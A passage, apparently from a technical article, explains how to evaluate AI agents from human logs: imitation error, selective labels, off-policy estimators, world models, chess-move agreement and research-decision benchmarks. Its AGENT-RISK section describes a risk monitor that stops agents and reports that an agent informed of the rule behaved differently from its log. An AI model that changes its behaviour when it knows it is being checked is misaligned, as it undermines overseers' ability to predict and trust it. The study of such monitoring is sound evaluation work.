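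The bound is loose when the imitator can recover from errors. A wrong tap in a phone app may take only a press of the back button to undo, whereas a driver who leaves the road may be unable to return. Suppose a single error adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward, and let ε′ be the error rate on states the imitator itself reaches. The expected extra loss is then at most uTε′. With u = 3 and ε′ = 0.02, this is 1.8 for the 30-step task, a tenth of the earlier bound.

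An evaluator can measure ε from a human log, but not ε′, which could be much larger. Measuring ε′ requires running the imitator and asking the expert what they would do in the states it reaches. Developers can also add those answers to the training data, so that the imitator learns to handle the consequences of its own errors. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train over several rounds and gradually shift control from the expert to the imitator. They report improved performance in a racing game, where the expert was human, and in Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

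### Good imitators that crash

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence that fitting a log differs from acting well. The study used records of people playing two simulated road games. It compared inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behavior, with behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action.

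In the highway game, 47 people tried to overtake other cars. Every fifth of a second, they could change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The researchers trained a separate imitator for each person and tested it on held-out traffic scenarios. On the logged states, the behavioral clones predicted 79.4% of the drivers' actions, and the overall frequencies of their actions were almost identical to the drivers', with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0065 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0).

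The researchers then let the clones drive. Their action frequencies stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the humans' on average, but their crash rates differed from those of the people they imitated by an average of 25.7 points. The people crashed in 72.9% of these episodes.

Kim and colleagues don't report the direction of the highway gap. But a program that always crashed would have a crash gap of 27.1 points, and one that never finished overtaking would have a completion gap of 14.6 points. The clones' completion gap was 14.1 points, so they probably crashed in almost every episode. Each person had only eight held-out episodes, so even a perfect imitator of the average driver would show a crash gap of about 12.5 points by chance.

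The 79.4% accuracy is the same as a program that never touched the controls would score, because people did nothing at 79.4% of the held-out steps. The few moments when a driver has to brake or change lanes hardly affect the accuracy, but a mistake in one of them can cause a crash.

In the second game, 52 people tried to cross roads on foot without being hit. Here the researchers report the direction of the difference:

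| Imitator | Same action as the person on logged states | Collision rate minus people's 45.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning, sampling its actions | 68.9% | +16.6 points |
| Behavioral cloning, always taking the likeliest action | 68.9% | −12.7 points |
| The researchers' method, SC-AIRL | 64.7% | −4.8 points |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | −25.1 points |
| Simple time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | +54.5 points |

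The time-to-collision rule matched people's overall action frequencies most closely, but it often took actions at the wrong time and collided in 99.5% of its attempts. Behavioral cloning had the best accuracy, but SC-AIRL's collision rate was closer to people's. The clones went from colliding more often than people to colliding less often when the researchers changed only how the clones' predictions were turned into actions. Checking only the most likely action on logged states would not have revealed this difference.

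The human collision rate comes from 416 crossings on eight shared maps, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The gaps for the clones and the simple rule are much too large to explain that way.

Distribution shift may not have caused all these collisions, since an imitator can also step in front of a car from an ordinary state. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could start live runs from logged states just before a difficult decision. If the imitator usually fails immediately, it is making bad choices in situations that humans reached, but if it fails only after many steps of its own, compounding errors are a more likely cause.

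### Testing on both kinds of state

Branching at several depths shows how much an agent depends on the human's earlier work. Suppose an agent wins 36% of games from the first move, 38% if people play the first ten moves for it, and 55% if they play the first twenty. The agent probably falls behind during moves 11 to 20, because letting people play those moves adds 17 points while the agent still finishes every game. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to use the same games at each depth, including any that end early. The result at depth zero also measures how well the agent works alone.

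Witty and colleagues suggest another option, passing control back and forth between a person and the agent, which suits products in which the two will share the work. This requires a live person or a model of one, because neither the recorded buyer nor the recorded seller can continue the negotiation after a $700 offer.

To add states from the agent's own runs, evaluators can let it work from the beginning, stop it at random moments, and ask people what they would do next. If the agent agrees with people on 75% of human states but only 55% of its own, the 75% figure is a poor guide to how it behaves when working alone. People may also disagree with one another more about the agent's states, because they would rarely have reached them themselves, so at least two people should answer each one. If people also finish some of the runs, evaluators can check whether a person could still rescue the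 position the agent had reached.

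## Estimating an agent's performance from the log alone

The log shows what happened after the human offered $800, but not what would have happened after an offer of $700. Off-policy evaluation estimates that missing outcome from the results of other people's negotiations.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Bail decisions have the same gap. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. The outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that a human selected, and those cases aren't a random sample.

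Suppose a judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants and 90 of them failed to return. An algorithm would also release 700, including 600 whom the judge released and 100 whom the judge jailed. We know that 60 of those 600 failed to return, but anywhere from none to all of the other 100 might have. The algorithm's total is therefore between 60 and 160, so we can't tell from the log whether it beats the judge's 90.

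The width of this range depends on how many cases the AI would accept that the human refused (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). If the algorithm released only the 600, the log would give an exact answer of 60. D'Amour saw both situations while advising a company that made small loans. The repayment records showed what would happen if an AI were stricter than the loan officers, but not if it were more generous.

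Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The evaluator treats those the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed until the algorithm's release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares the two failure rates. The method requires judges who see similar mixes of defendants, and it suits decisions with two options, only one of which hides the outcome. In a negotiation, however, a buyer can open at hundreds of prices, and each negotiation shows the result of only one.

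### Keeping only the events that match

Evaluation is much easier if a computer made the logged choices at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used such a log from Yahoo's front page, where a program picked the featured article for some visitors at random from about 20. To evaluate a new policy, they went through the log one visit at a time. If the policy chose the article that the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit and checked whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, they skipped it. The estimate is the click rate among the visits they kept:

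V̂ = Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the policy's choice on visit i matches the logged choice and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

Because the program's choice did not depend on the visitor, the matching visits are a random sample of all visits. With K articles to choose from, the method keeps one visit in K, or about 2 million of the 40 million in Yahoo's main log.

Yahoo was also using one of the policies live, so the researchers could check its estimated click rate against the live one. The two were very close on each of ten days, once the researchers counted a person's repeated views of an article as one. For three algorithms that kept learning as they ran, the ratio of estimated to live click rates varied from day to day, partly because Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the live page. But the ratio varied by similar amounts for all three, so comparisons between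 them remained reliable.

People don't choose at random, so matching on a human log can mislead. If an evaluator keeps only the negotiations in which the buyer opened at 70% of the asking price, many of them might involve damaged cameras.

### Weighting the logged episodes

*Importance sampling* handles logs in which some actions were more likely than others. At each step, it divides the probability that the agent would take the logged action by the probability that the person would:

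ρₜ = π_e(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π_e is the evaluation policy and π_b is the behavior policy. The weight of an episode, w, is the product of its ratios over all steps. If Rᵢ is the result of episode i and N is the number of episodes, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

A logged episode gets more weight if the agent would have been more likely than the person to take the actions in it, and no weight if the agent would never have taken them.

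Suppose people open at $700 in 20% of negotiations and the agent would do so in 60%, with all other openings at $800. For simplicity, assume that people do the rest of the bargaining in both cases. Each $700 opening then gets a weight of 3 and each $800 opening a weight of 0.5. If half of the $700 openings lead to a sale at $775 and 80% of the $800 openings lead to a sale at $850, the buyer gains an average of $87.50 after a $700 opening and $80 after an $800 opening. People gain $81.50 on average, and the estimate for the agent is 0.2 × 3 × $87.50 + 0.8 × 0.5 × $80 = $84.50.

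When rewards arrive during the episode, as points do in an Atari game, the evaluator can use *per-decision importance sampling*, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ (ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ) rₜ

Later actions can't change points the player has already won, so leaving out the ratios for those actions removes noise. This doesn't help in a negotiation where the only reward is the final price.

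*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The result is an average of outcomes that occurred, so it can't fall outside their range. It is slightly biased in small samples but usually much less noisy. On Yahoo's log, a policy that always makes the same choice for a given visitor has a weight of K on every matching visit and 0 on the rest, so this formula gives exactly the matching estimate.

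### Predicting the missing outcomes

The evaluator can instead fit a model, Q̂(h, a), that predicts the result of each action, and average its predictions over the actions the agent would choose:

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ π_e(a | hᵢ) Q̂(hᵢ, a)

where hᵢ is the starting history of episode i. This *direct method* uses every episode and doesn't need the human's action probabilities. But its predictions can be badly wrong for actions that people rarely took.

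*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for a single decision, which in the present notation is

V̂_DR = V̂(h) + ρ [r − Q̂(h, a)]

V̂(h) is the model's prediction for the agent, and the term in brackets is the model's error on the action the person took. In the camera example, suppose the model wrongly predicts a gain of $100 from opening at $700. It then predicts 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $80 = $92 for the agent. The logged $700 openings earned $12.50 less than predicted, so the correction lowers the estimate by an average of 0.2 × 3 × $12.50 = $7.50, back to $84.50.

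The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of decisions. But the corrections for later steps still involve products of ratios, so they can become very noisy.

### Three assumptions that human logs usually break

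Importance sampling requires the probability of every logged action. Yahoo knew that its program had picked each article with probability 1/K, but nobody knows how likely a particular buyer was to offer $800. The evaluator has to estimate that probability from other buyers' behavior, and small errors multiply across steps. If the estimates are 10% too low at each of 20 steps, the episode's weight is about eight times too large.

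The log must also have *coverage*, meaning that people sometimes take each action the agent might take in the same situation. In symbols, π_b(a | h) must be above zero wherever π_e(a | h) is. Skilled people often choose alike, which leaves the alternatives untested. For instance, if good chess players never give up a queen in some position, the log can't show whether an agent that does so has blundered or found a good new move. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even if no relevant information is missing from the log.

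Finally, the log must include everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. Suppose buyers open lower when a photo shows a scratch, and sellers of scratched cameras accept lower offers. If the log leaves out the photo, a $700 opening will look safer than it is for an undamaged camera. Similarly, if strong chess players prefer a risky move and play better afterward, the move will look better than it is unless the evaluator accounts for their strength.

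*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden causes makes evaluations misleading, and instead derives a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only partial answers when a judge may have seen more than the record contains. To get a single answer, it has to assume coverage and assume that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing.

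### How few long games match

Even if all three assumptions hold, long episodes can leave almost no games to average. An agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation might have a 60% chance of matching the logged human at each step, slightly better than Maia-3's record on human chess moves. Importance sampling gives weight to a game only if the agent matches the human at every step. Of 10,000 ten-step games, 10,000 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 60, would count. Of 10,000 twenty-step games, the expected number is 0.37, so there will usually be none. Getting 60 twenty-step games would require logging about 1.6 million.

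The surviving games are also a poor sample. Suppose half the ten-step games are ones where the right move is usually obvious, and the agent matches people at 80% of steps in those and 40% in the rest. The average is still 60%, and about 537 games now survive, but probably only about one of them comes from the harder half.

More importantly, every game with a nonzero weight is one that a person played exactly as the agent would have, so these games provide the least evidence about the agent's distinctive choices. If the agent makes a move that nobody in the log made in that position, every game that reached the position gets a weight of zero. The estimate is therefore the same whether that move is brilliant or terrible.

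### A warning from hospital records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied these estimators to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, doctors had chosen how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers grouped the doses into 25 combinations, trained a program to choose among them, and estimated how well its policy would do. They scored survival as 100 and death as −100.

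The test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had been treated exactly as the program recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched the full treatment of only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six intervals.

The estimators failed in different ways. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A learned model of outcomes gave about 70. Later rewards counted for less, so a value of 50 would already have meant that every patient survived, and 70 would have meant no deaths and stays less than half as long as usual.

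Weighted importance sampling gave the highest rank to a policy of never treating anyone. Only patients whose doctors had given them neither treatment matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

Lack of coverage also affected the program's recommendations. Almost all of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program tended to recommend minimal treatment for them, which doctors had hardly ever tried. The recommendations also depended on how the researchers summarized each patient's condition. When they sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

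Gottesman and colleagues also criticize the simpler argument that a program gives good advice if patients were most likely to survive when the doctor's dose was close to its recommendation. They found this pattern for the program, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most doses were also tiny compared with the largest ones, so the patients whose doses were far from almost any recommendation were those who had received very large doses. A game or negotiation agent could likewise agree with winners more often than with losers just because winning positions are easier to play.

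The researchers recommend checking how many episodes carry weight, and evaluating policies that resemble current practice or that spread their choices over several treatments.

An evaluator can go further and change only one decision. If the agent chooses the opening offer and people handle the rest, each episode's weight is a single ratio, so with a 60% match rate, 6,000 of 10,000 games count, however long they are. This method measures only the effect of the opening offer, and it still requires coverage and no hidden causes. But a log as large as eBay's probably includes many buyers who opened near 70% of the asking price.

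### Actions written as free text

Coverage is much worse for language agents because their actions are text. Two buyers who both offer $700 will rarely write the same message, so hardly any logged message will match the agent's exactly. The evaluator can reduce each message to its price, which restores some coverage, but this assumes that the seller doesn't care about tone.

Calculating the probability of an action can also be impractical. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-based household task in which a model wrote a command to go to the garbage can when it was already there. The software rejected the command and substituted a similar valid one, which sent the model to a cabinet. The probability of going to the cabinet is therefore the total probability of every text that the software would have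 turned into the cabinet command, and there are too many such texts to list.

As an approximation, Liu and colleagues used the probability of the executed command's text, then compared the models that produced their logs with the agents under evaluation. The importance weights of individual episodes ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. In one test, the doubly robust method produced a score estimate with a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰, although real scores lay between 0 and 1.

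### Simulating the environment with a diffusion model

To avoid importance weights, Liu and colleagues trained a *world model*, a program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Theirs is a diffusion model, which produces a prediction by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, as many image generators do. The model predicts a compact numerical version of the next observation, an adapter converts this into a form the agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. These steps repeat until the simulated episode ends. Errors can still build up from step to step, as they do when an imitator acts alone.

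The researchers tested this on text-based versions of question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The logs came from other language models, not from people or the agents being evaluated. To get agents of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then compared the estimated ranking of these versions with their ranking in real runs.

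The average rank correlation over six comparisons was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The next best method, weighted importance sampling, averaged 0.48. The researchers attribute some of its success to ties caused by rounding extremely small numbers. Ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank the agents backward.

The estimated scores themselves were far too high:

| Task | Agent, real score | Agent, estimate | Random actions, real score | Random actions, estimate |
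|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household tasks, earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| Household tasks, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Online shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In the household tasks, an agent acting at random never succeeded, but the world model scored it 0.541 in one comparison and 0.778 in the other. An evaluator could use this method to decide which agents to test live, but not to estimate how often they would succeed.

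The evidence on rankings is also limited. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, and the 95% confidence interval for the earlier household agent's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking increasingly random versions of one agent is probably easier than ranking different agents of similar quality. The sixth comparison combined versions of two question-answering agents and still had a correlation of 0.81. But both agents came from the same family as the model that produced the log, so a log of human actions would be a harder test.

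### Replaying a rule that stops the agent

A log is much more useful when the proposed change can only end an episode early. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao and colleagues tested such a change with AI agents that type commands on an isolated computer. A second model scored the risk of each command, and the proposed rule would stop the agent the first time a score passed a threshold. Stopping doesn't require any new response from the computer, so the evaluator can read the log up to that point, count any harm that has already occurred and ignore the rest. The evaluator also has to decide how to count a stopped episode. Zhao and colleagues counted it as a failed task with no further harm.

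From 1,000 logged episodes, the researchers predicted that the agent would break the safety rules in 3.9% of episodes under the stopping rule. In 1,000 live runs, it did so in 3.0%. The difference is within the three-percentage-point margin they had set in advance, but that margin is generous when harm is so rare. An airline customer-service test provides better evidence. The violation rate predicted from the log was 46.3%, and the live rate was 46.2%, compared with 51.2% without the stopping rule.

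The log has to record when harm occurred. With 300 episodes and a record of harm at each step, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate was 6.4%. The limit rose to 15.9% when the log showed only whether an episode included harm, because some of the harm might have come before the stop.

Logs were less informative about rules that refuse a command and let the agent try something else, because the logged agents had never faced a refusal. From the log alone, the harm rate under one such rule could be anywhere from 10.0% to 45.1%. Restarting only the affected episodes from saved states gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the live rate of 16.5%.

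Given the logged inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all 99 episodes that the researchers tested, and a new model reproduced none. This fits Gonuguntla's finding that most logged steps stop being valid soon after a switch between models. An agent that replaces a person would probably be no better at reproducing logged episodes.

Replay also assumes that nobody behaves differently because of the change. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the stopping rule, the rule stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 on the same tasks when the agent didn't know. The stopping rate predicted from the log was about seven percentage points too low for the informed agent. Harm occurred in 10 episodes in both cases. The agent may have been reacting to the rule or just to a different prompt, but either way the log no longer described its behavior. The same could happen with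 the camera, since a seller who knows that the buyer is an AI may respond to $700 differently from the sellers in the log, who were dealing with people.

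## Measuring agreement with human choices

An evaluator can calculate an agreement rate from the choices alone, without the episode outcomes that off-policy evaluation requires. But the evaluator has to define what counts as the same choice, and the definition can greatly change the score.

### One agent, many scores

Suppose four sellers have each countered at $900, and each buyer can accept, make another offer or leave. The table shows what each buyer did and the probabilities an agent gave the three actions.

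| Negotiation | Person's choice | Agent: accept | Agent: counter | Agent: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counter | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | Counter | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | Accept | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | Leave | 30% | 60% | 10% |

*Exact match* compares the agent's most likely action with the person's, as WereAlign does with votes in Werewolf. This agent would counter every time, so it matches two of the four people and scores 50%.

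*Top-k match* counts a success if the person's action is among the agent's k most likely actions. With k = 2, the third negotiation also counts and the score is 75%. With k = 3, every agent scores 100%, so a top-k score means little unless the reader knows how many actions were available.

An evaluator can also average *the probability given to the person's action*, which is 47.5% here. The agent would have the same exact-match rate, on average, if it drew each action at random from its own probabilities. Researchers more often report *perplexity*:

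perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | hᵢ))

where n is the number of moments and aᵢ is the person's action at moment i. The result is about 2.7, so the agent is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely actions. Perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the agent had given leaving a probability of 0.1% in the fourth negotiation, the average probability would fall only to 45%, but perplexity would rise to 8.5. Both measures require the agent's probabilities, which companies that host models don't always reveal.

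*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the agent and the people made each choice as often as they did, but independently of each other. The agent always counters and people counter half the time, so pₑ is 50%, the same as pₒ, and kappa is 0.

Suppose an agent makes a counteroffer in four cases where the person countered twice, accepted once and left once. If experienced negotiators consider a counteroffer reasonable in all four cases, the agent scores 100% when measured against a *set of acceptable actions*. A *similarity judge*, usually a language model, can give partial credit. It might give half a point for countering when the person accepted, because both choices can lead to a sale, and nothing for countering when the person left. The agent would then score 62.5%.

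Kappa is most useful when one action is very common. Suppose people counter at 80 of 100 moments and accept at the other 20. An agent that always counters agrees with them 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0. A second agent also counters 80 times and accepts 20 times, and it matches the person at 76 moments. Its pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The second agent has a lower agreement rate but a higher kappa, because only its choices vary with the person's. In the highway game described earlier, a program that never touched the controls would match drivers 79.4% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

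In chess, a player often has dozens of legal moves, so chance agreement is lower and correcting for it matters less. Kappa also depends on how common each action is, so kappas from logs with very different mixes of actions aren't directly comparable.

### Accepting any route that people took

An evaluator can build a set of acceptable actions from the log. *ElderBench* contains 249 smartphone tasks that 28 older adults in China described in their own words. For 119 of them, annotators recorded several ways of completing the task on real phones. Software then merged equivalent screens based on their text and layout, producing a graph in which each node is a screen and each arrow is an action that someone took there.

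An agent's action counts as a match if it follows any arrow from the current screen. A tap can land up to 50 pixels from the recorded one, and typed text only has to match approximately. The agent can begin on one person's route and finish on another's, a combination that nobody recorded. To complete the task, it must reach the final screen and declare that it has finished.

Even with this wider matching, the best agent, UI-Venus-1.5, completed only 31% of the tasks. The other 130 tasks ran in live apps, where the best model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, completed 76%, compared with 16% of the graph tasks. The paper suggests that the graph may be too strict, because it contains only actions that people demonstrated, whereas an agent in a live app can recover from a detour. But the graph tasks may instead be harder, since they use different apps and include payments and ride-hailing.

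Scoring whole tasks also makes agreement look lower than scoring individual steps does. An agent that takes an accepted action 90% of the time at each of ten steps completes about 35% of the tasks.

### How often people agree with one another

An agreement rate of 50% could be excellent or poor, depending on how much people's choices vary in the same situation. If a share pₐ of comparable people choose action a, two of them picked at random agree with probability Σₐ pₐ². The highest exact-match rate an agent can expect in that situation is the largest pₐ, which it gets by always choosing the most common action.

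| Situation | Shares choosing each action | Two people agree | Best possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensible move | 98%, 2% | 96% | 98% |
| Two reasonable moves | 60%, 40% | 52% | 60% |
| Five equally popular moves | 20% each | 20% | 20% |

A match rate of 50% would be very poor in the first situation, about as good as another person's in the second, and impossible for any agent to sustain in the third. An agent that always chooses the most popular action can match people more often than they match one another, but this doesn't make it more humanlike, since real people sometimes choose a less popular one.

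To measure human-human agreement, an evaluator needs several people of similar skill to face the same situation with the same information. Most logs contain only one person's choice, so the evaluator usually has to show a sample of branch points to new people. If the new people know less than the original person did, the measured agreement can be lower than it would be among people with the original person's information.

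### Predicting chess moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured agreement with human chess players in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They tried to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make, instead of the best move. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine rating ranges from 1100 to 1900 and tested programs on about 500,000 positions from each range.

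The researchers compared their own program, Maia, with two kinds of strong chess engine. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and Leela learned by playing against itself. Maia is a set of nine neural networks, each trained on human games from one rating range.

Chess websites often weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this doesn't make its moves more human. Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest best predicted the moves of players at almost every rating, including weak ones. Leela matched human moves more often than Stockfish did, at a fairly constant rate across ratings. Each Maia network best predicted the moves of players near the rating it had trained on.

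Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that receives both players' ratings. They tested it on slower games, with players in three groups by rating:

| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
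| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

In this test, both engines matched the moves of stronger players more often, probably because stronger players are better at finding the engine's move. At every skill level, the engines matched human moves less often than Maia-2 did, although they play far better chess.

Maia-2's average match rate was less than two percentage points above that of the best single Maia network. The difference in probabilities was larger. Perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07, which, under the usual definition, means the typical probability given to the person's move rose from about 21% to 25%. Tang and colleagues also checked whether the probability of the correct move rose steadily as they raised the player's rating, as one would expect if people improve gradually. It did in 27% of sampled positions for Maia-2 and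 1% for the original networks.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a language-model-style program trained on 91 million fast games. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia network closest to each player's rating. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wasn't designed to play chess, matched 53.7%, though it may have seen a lot of chess in training.

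The 2026 models described earlier, Maia-3 and the clock-aware model by Dziwniel and Lu, match 57% to 58% of human moves with the same filters. The best match rate has therefore risen by only about two percentage points since Allie. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of their model barely helped and concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit.

The models may also be close to the highest agreement any program could achieve, but nobody can tell without knowing how often comparable players choose the same move. Some positions recur often enough to measure this. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used positions that hundreds of people had faced to predict where many of them would make a serious mistake. But many such positions probably come from openings, which the usual test leaves out.

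The average also combines easy and hard predictions. Allie correctly predicted 74% of castling moves and 87% of pawn promotions, so a program that matched 56% of promotions would be doing badly.

### The next step in a research project

A chess engine can estimate which of two moves is stronger, but in research, often nobody knows whether a different experiment would have been better. Two researchers may also describe the same plan in completely different words. Several recent studies therefore take what the researchers did as the reference and have a language model judge how similar the agent's choice is to it.

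*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResearchTrails, a dataset built from the code histories of 599 papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. GPT-5.6 Sol read each project's saved code changes in order and grouped them into decisions, such as replacing a training objective or adding a comparison. Software rejected any decision without an exact supporting excerpt from the code.

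The dataset contains 13,271 decisions. The researchers later abandoned about 12% of them and replaced another 12%, so the dataset includes false starts that papers usually omit. But every project in the dataset led to a paper, and only about 4% of the conference papers examined had a usable history.

In the main test, a model sees the first one, two or three decisions in a project and predicts the next. A judge gives up to two points for predicting the right part of the project and up to two for the right kind of action. A model that predicts replacing the tokenizer when the researchers replaced the optimizer gets two points. The score ignores specific values, so a model that predicts a batch size of 128 when the researchers chose 32 gets all four.

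The table shows average scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 134 projects, with different kinds of help and two different judges:

| Help given to the model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| Advice distilled from other projects' final papers | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Two relevant project histories | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| Advice distilled from other projects' histories | 1.62 | 1.83 |

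Changing the judge raised every score by about 0.2 points, and the best advice raised them by about 0.3. The ranking of the methods barely changed with the judge, so these scores are better for comparing methods than for measuring how close a model is to human researchers.

To check the judges, Gong and colleagues had Opus 5 write variations on 100 real decisions. Both judges gave exact copies and faithful paraphrases the full four points and gave unrelated decisions about 0.1. Decisions written to deserve two points received 2.39 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.68 from Opus 5. The judges therefore score clear matches and mismatches correctly but score partial matches somewhat too high, and many real predictions are probably partial matches. Comparing the judges' scores with human ratings of real predictions would provide stronger evidence.

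One possible reason for the higher scores is that the model learned what researchers usually do next without getting better at judging what this project needs. The advice is to predict a small extension of the latest decision when in doubt, and to leave out numbers and names, which don't count toward the total.

Gong and colleagues conclude that decision histories improve scientific exploration beyond what final papers can teach. Their scores show that histories help a model predict researchers' decisions, but not that the predicted decisions would lead to better research. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision is still an open question.

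### Reconstructing published papers

The ResearchTrails papers date from 2022 to 2025, so a recent model may have read some of them. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* by testing an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no internet access, on 152 papers published after its training data ended. The papers were all selected for talks at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference.

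The study divided each paper into three tasks and gave the agent the human researchers' work as input for the later ones, so a bad idea from the agent couldn't lead to a bad experiment plan. The study's measure, AutoHRS, runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | What the agent received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Earlier papers and a broad topic | 0.29 for the best idea, 0.15 for all ideas |
| Plan experiments | The researchers' idea | 0.36 |
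| Write the paper | The idea, plan and findings | 0.65 |

The scoring behind the 0.29 figure is more lenient than it looks. The agent could propose any number of ideas, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest against the real paper. This is similar to top-k matching with no fixed k.

For scoring, a language model turned each human paper into a checklist, and people removed or revised vague items. Another model then checked each idea against the list, giving 1 point for an item that was present, 0.5 for one that was partly present and 0 for one that was absent. The best ideas fully matched 42% of the items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method.

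Si and colleagues compared the scores with those of three human annotators on 20 examples. The rank correlations were 0.70 for ideas, 0.64 for experiments and 0.68 for writing. With 20 examples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The researchers also chose the weights for the parts of the checklist to maximize the correlation with human judgments, so it would probably be lower on new examples.

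The agent received much more of the human researchers' work before writing than before proposing ideas, so the three scores don't show that it is better at writing than at having ideas. More information also raised scores within the idea task, where they rose each time the topic became more specific, even though the problem and method weren't revealed.

Si and colleagues infer that automated researchers still differ substantially from people, and recommend making the systems' decisions more humanlike. The first conclusion fits the scores, at least for the models they tested, which were well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared in November 2026. The recommendation assumes that the human decision was better, though a different idea could be just as good. The researchers used human decisions as the reference because the value of a new idea is hard to establish. It would also help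 to know how a second human team would score with the same earlier papers and topic, because that team probably wouldn't reproduce the published idea either.

### A human yardstick for research ideas

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They then compared groups of 300 proposals with the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. The experiments covered six models and more than 90,000 proposals.

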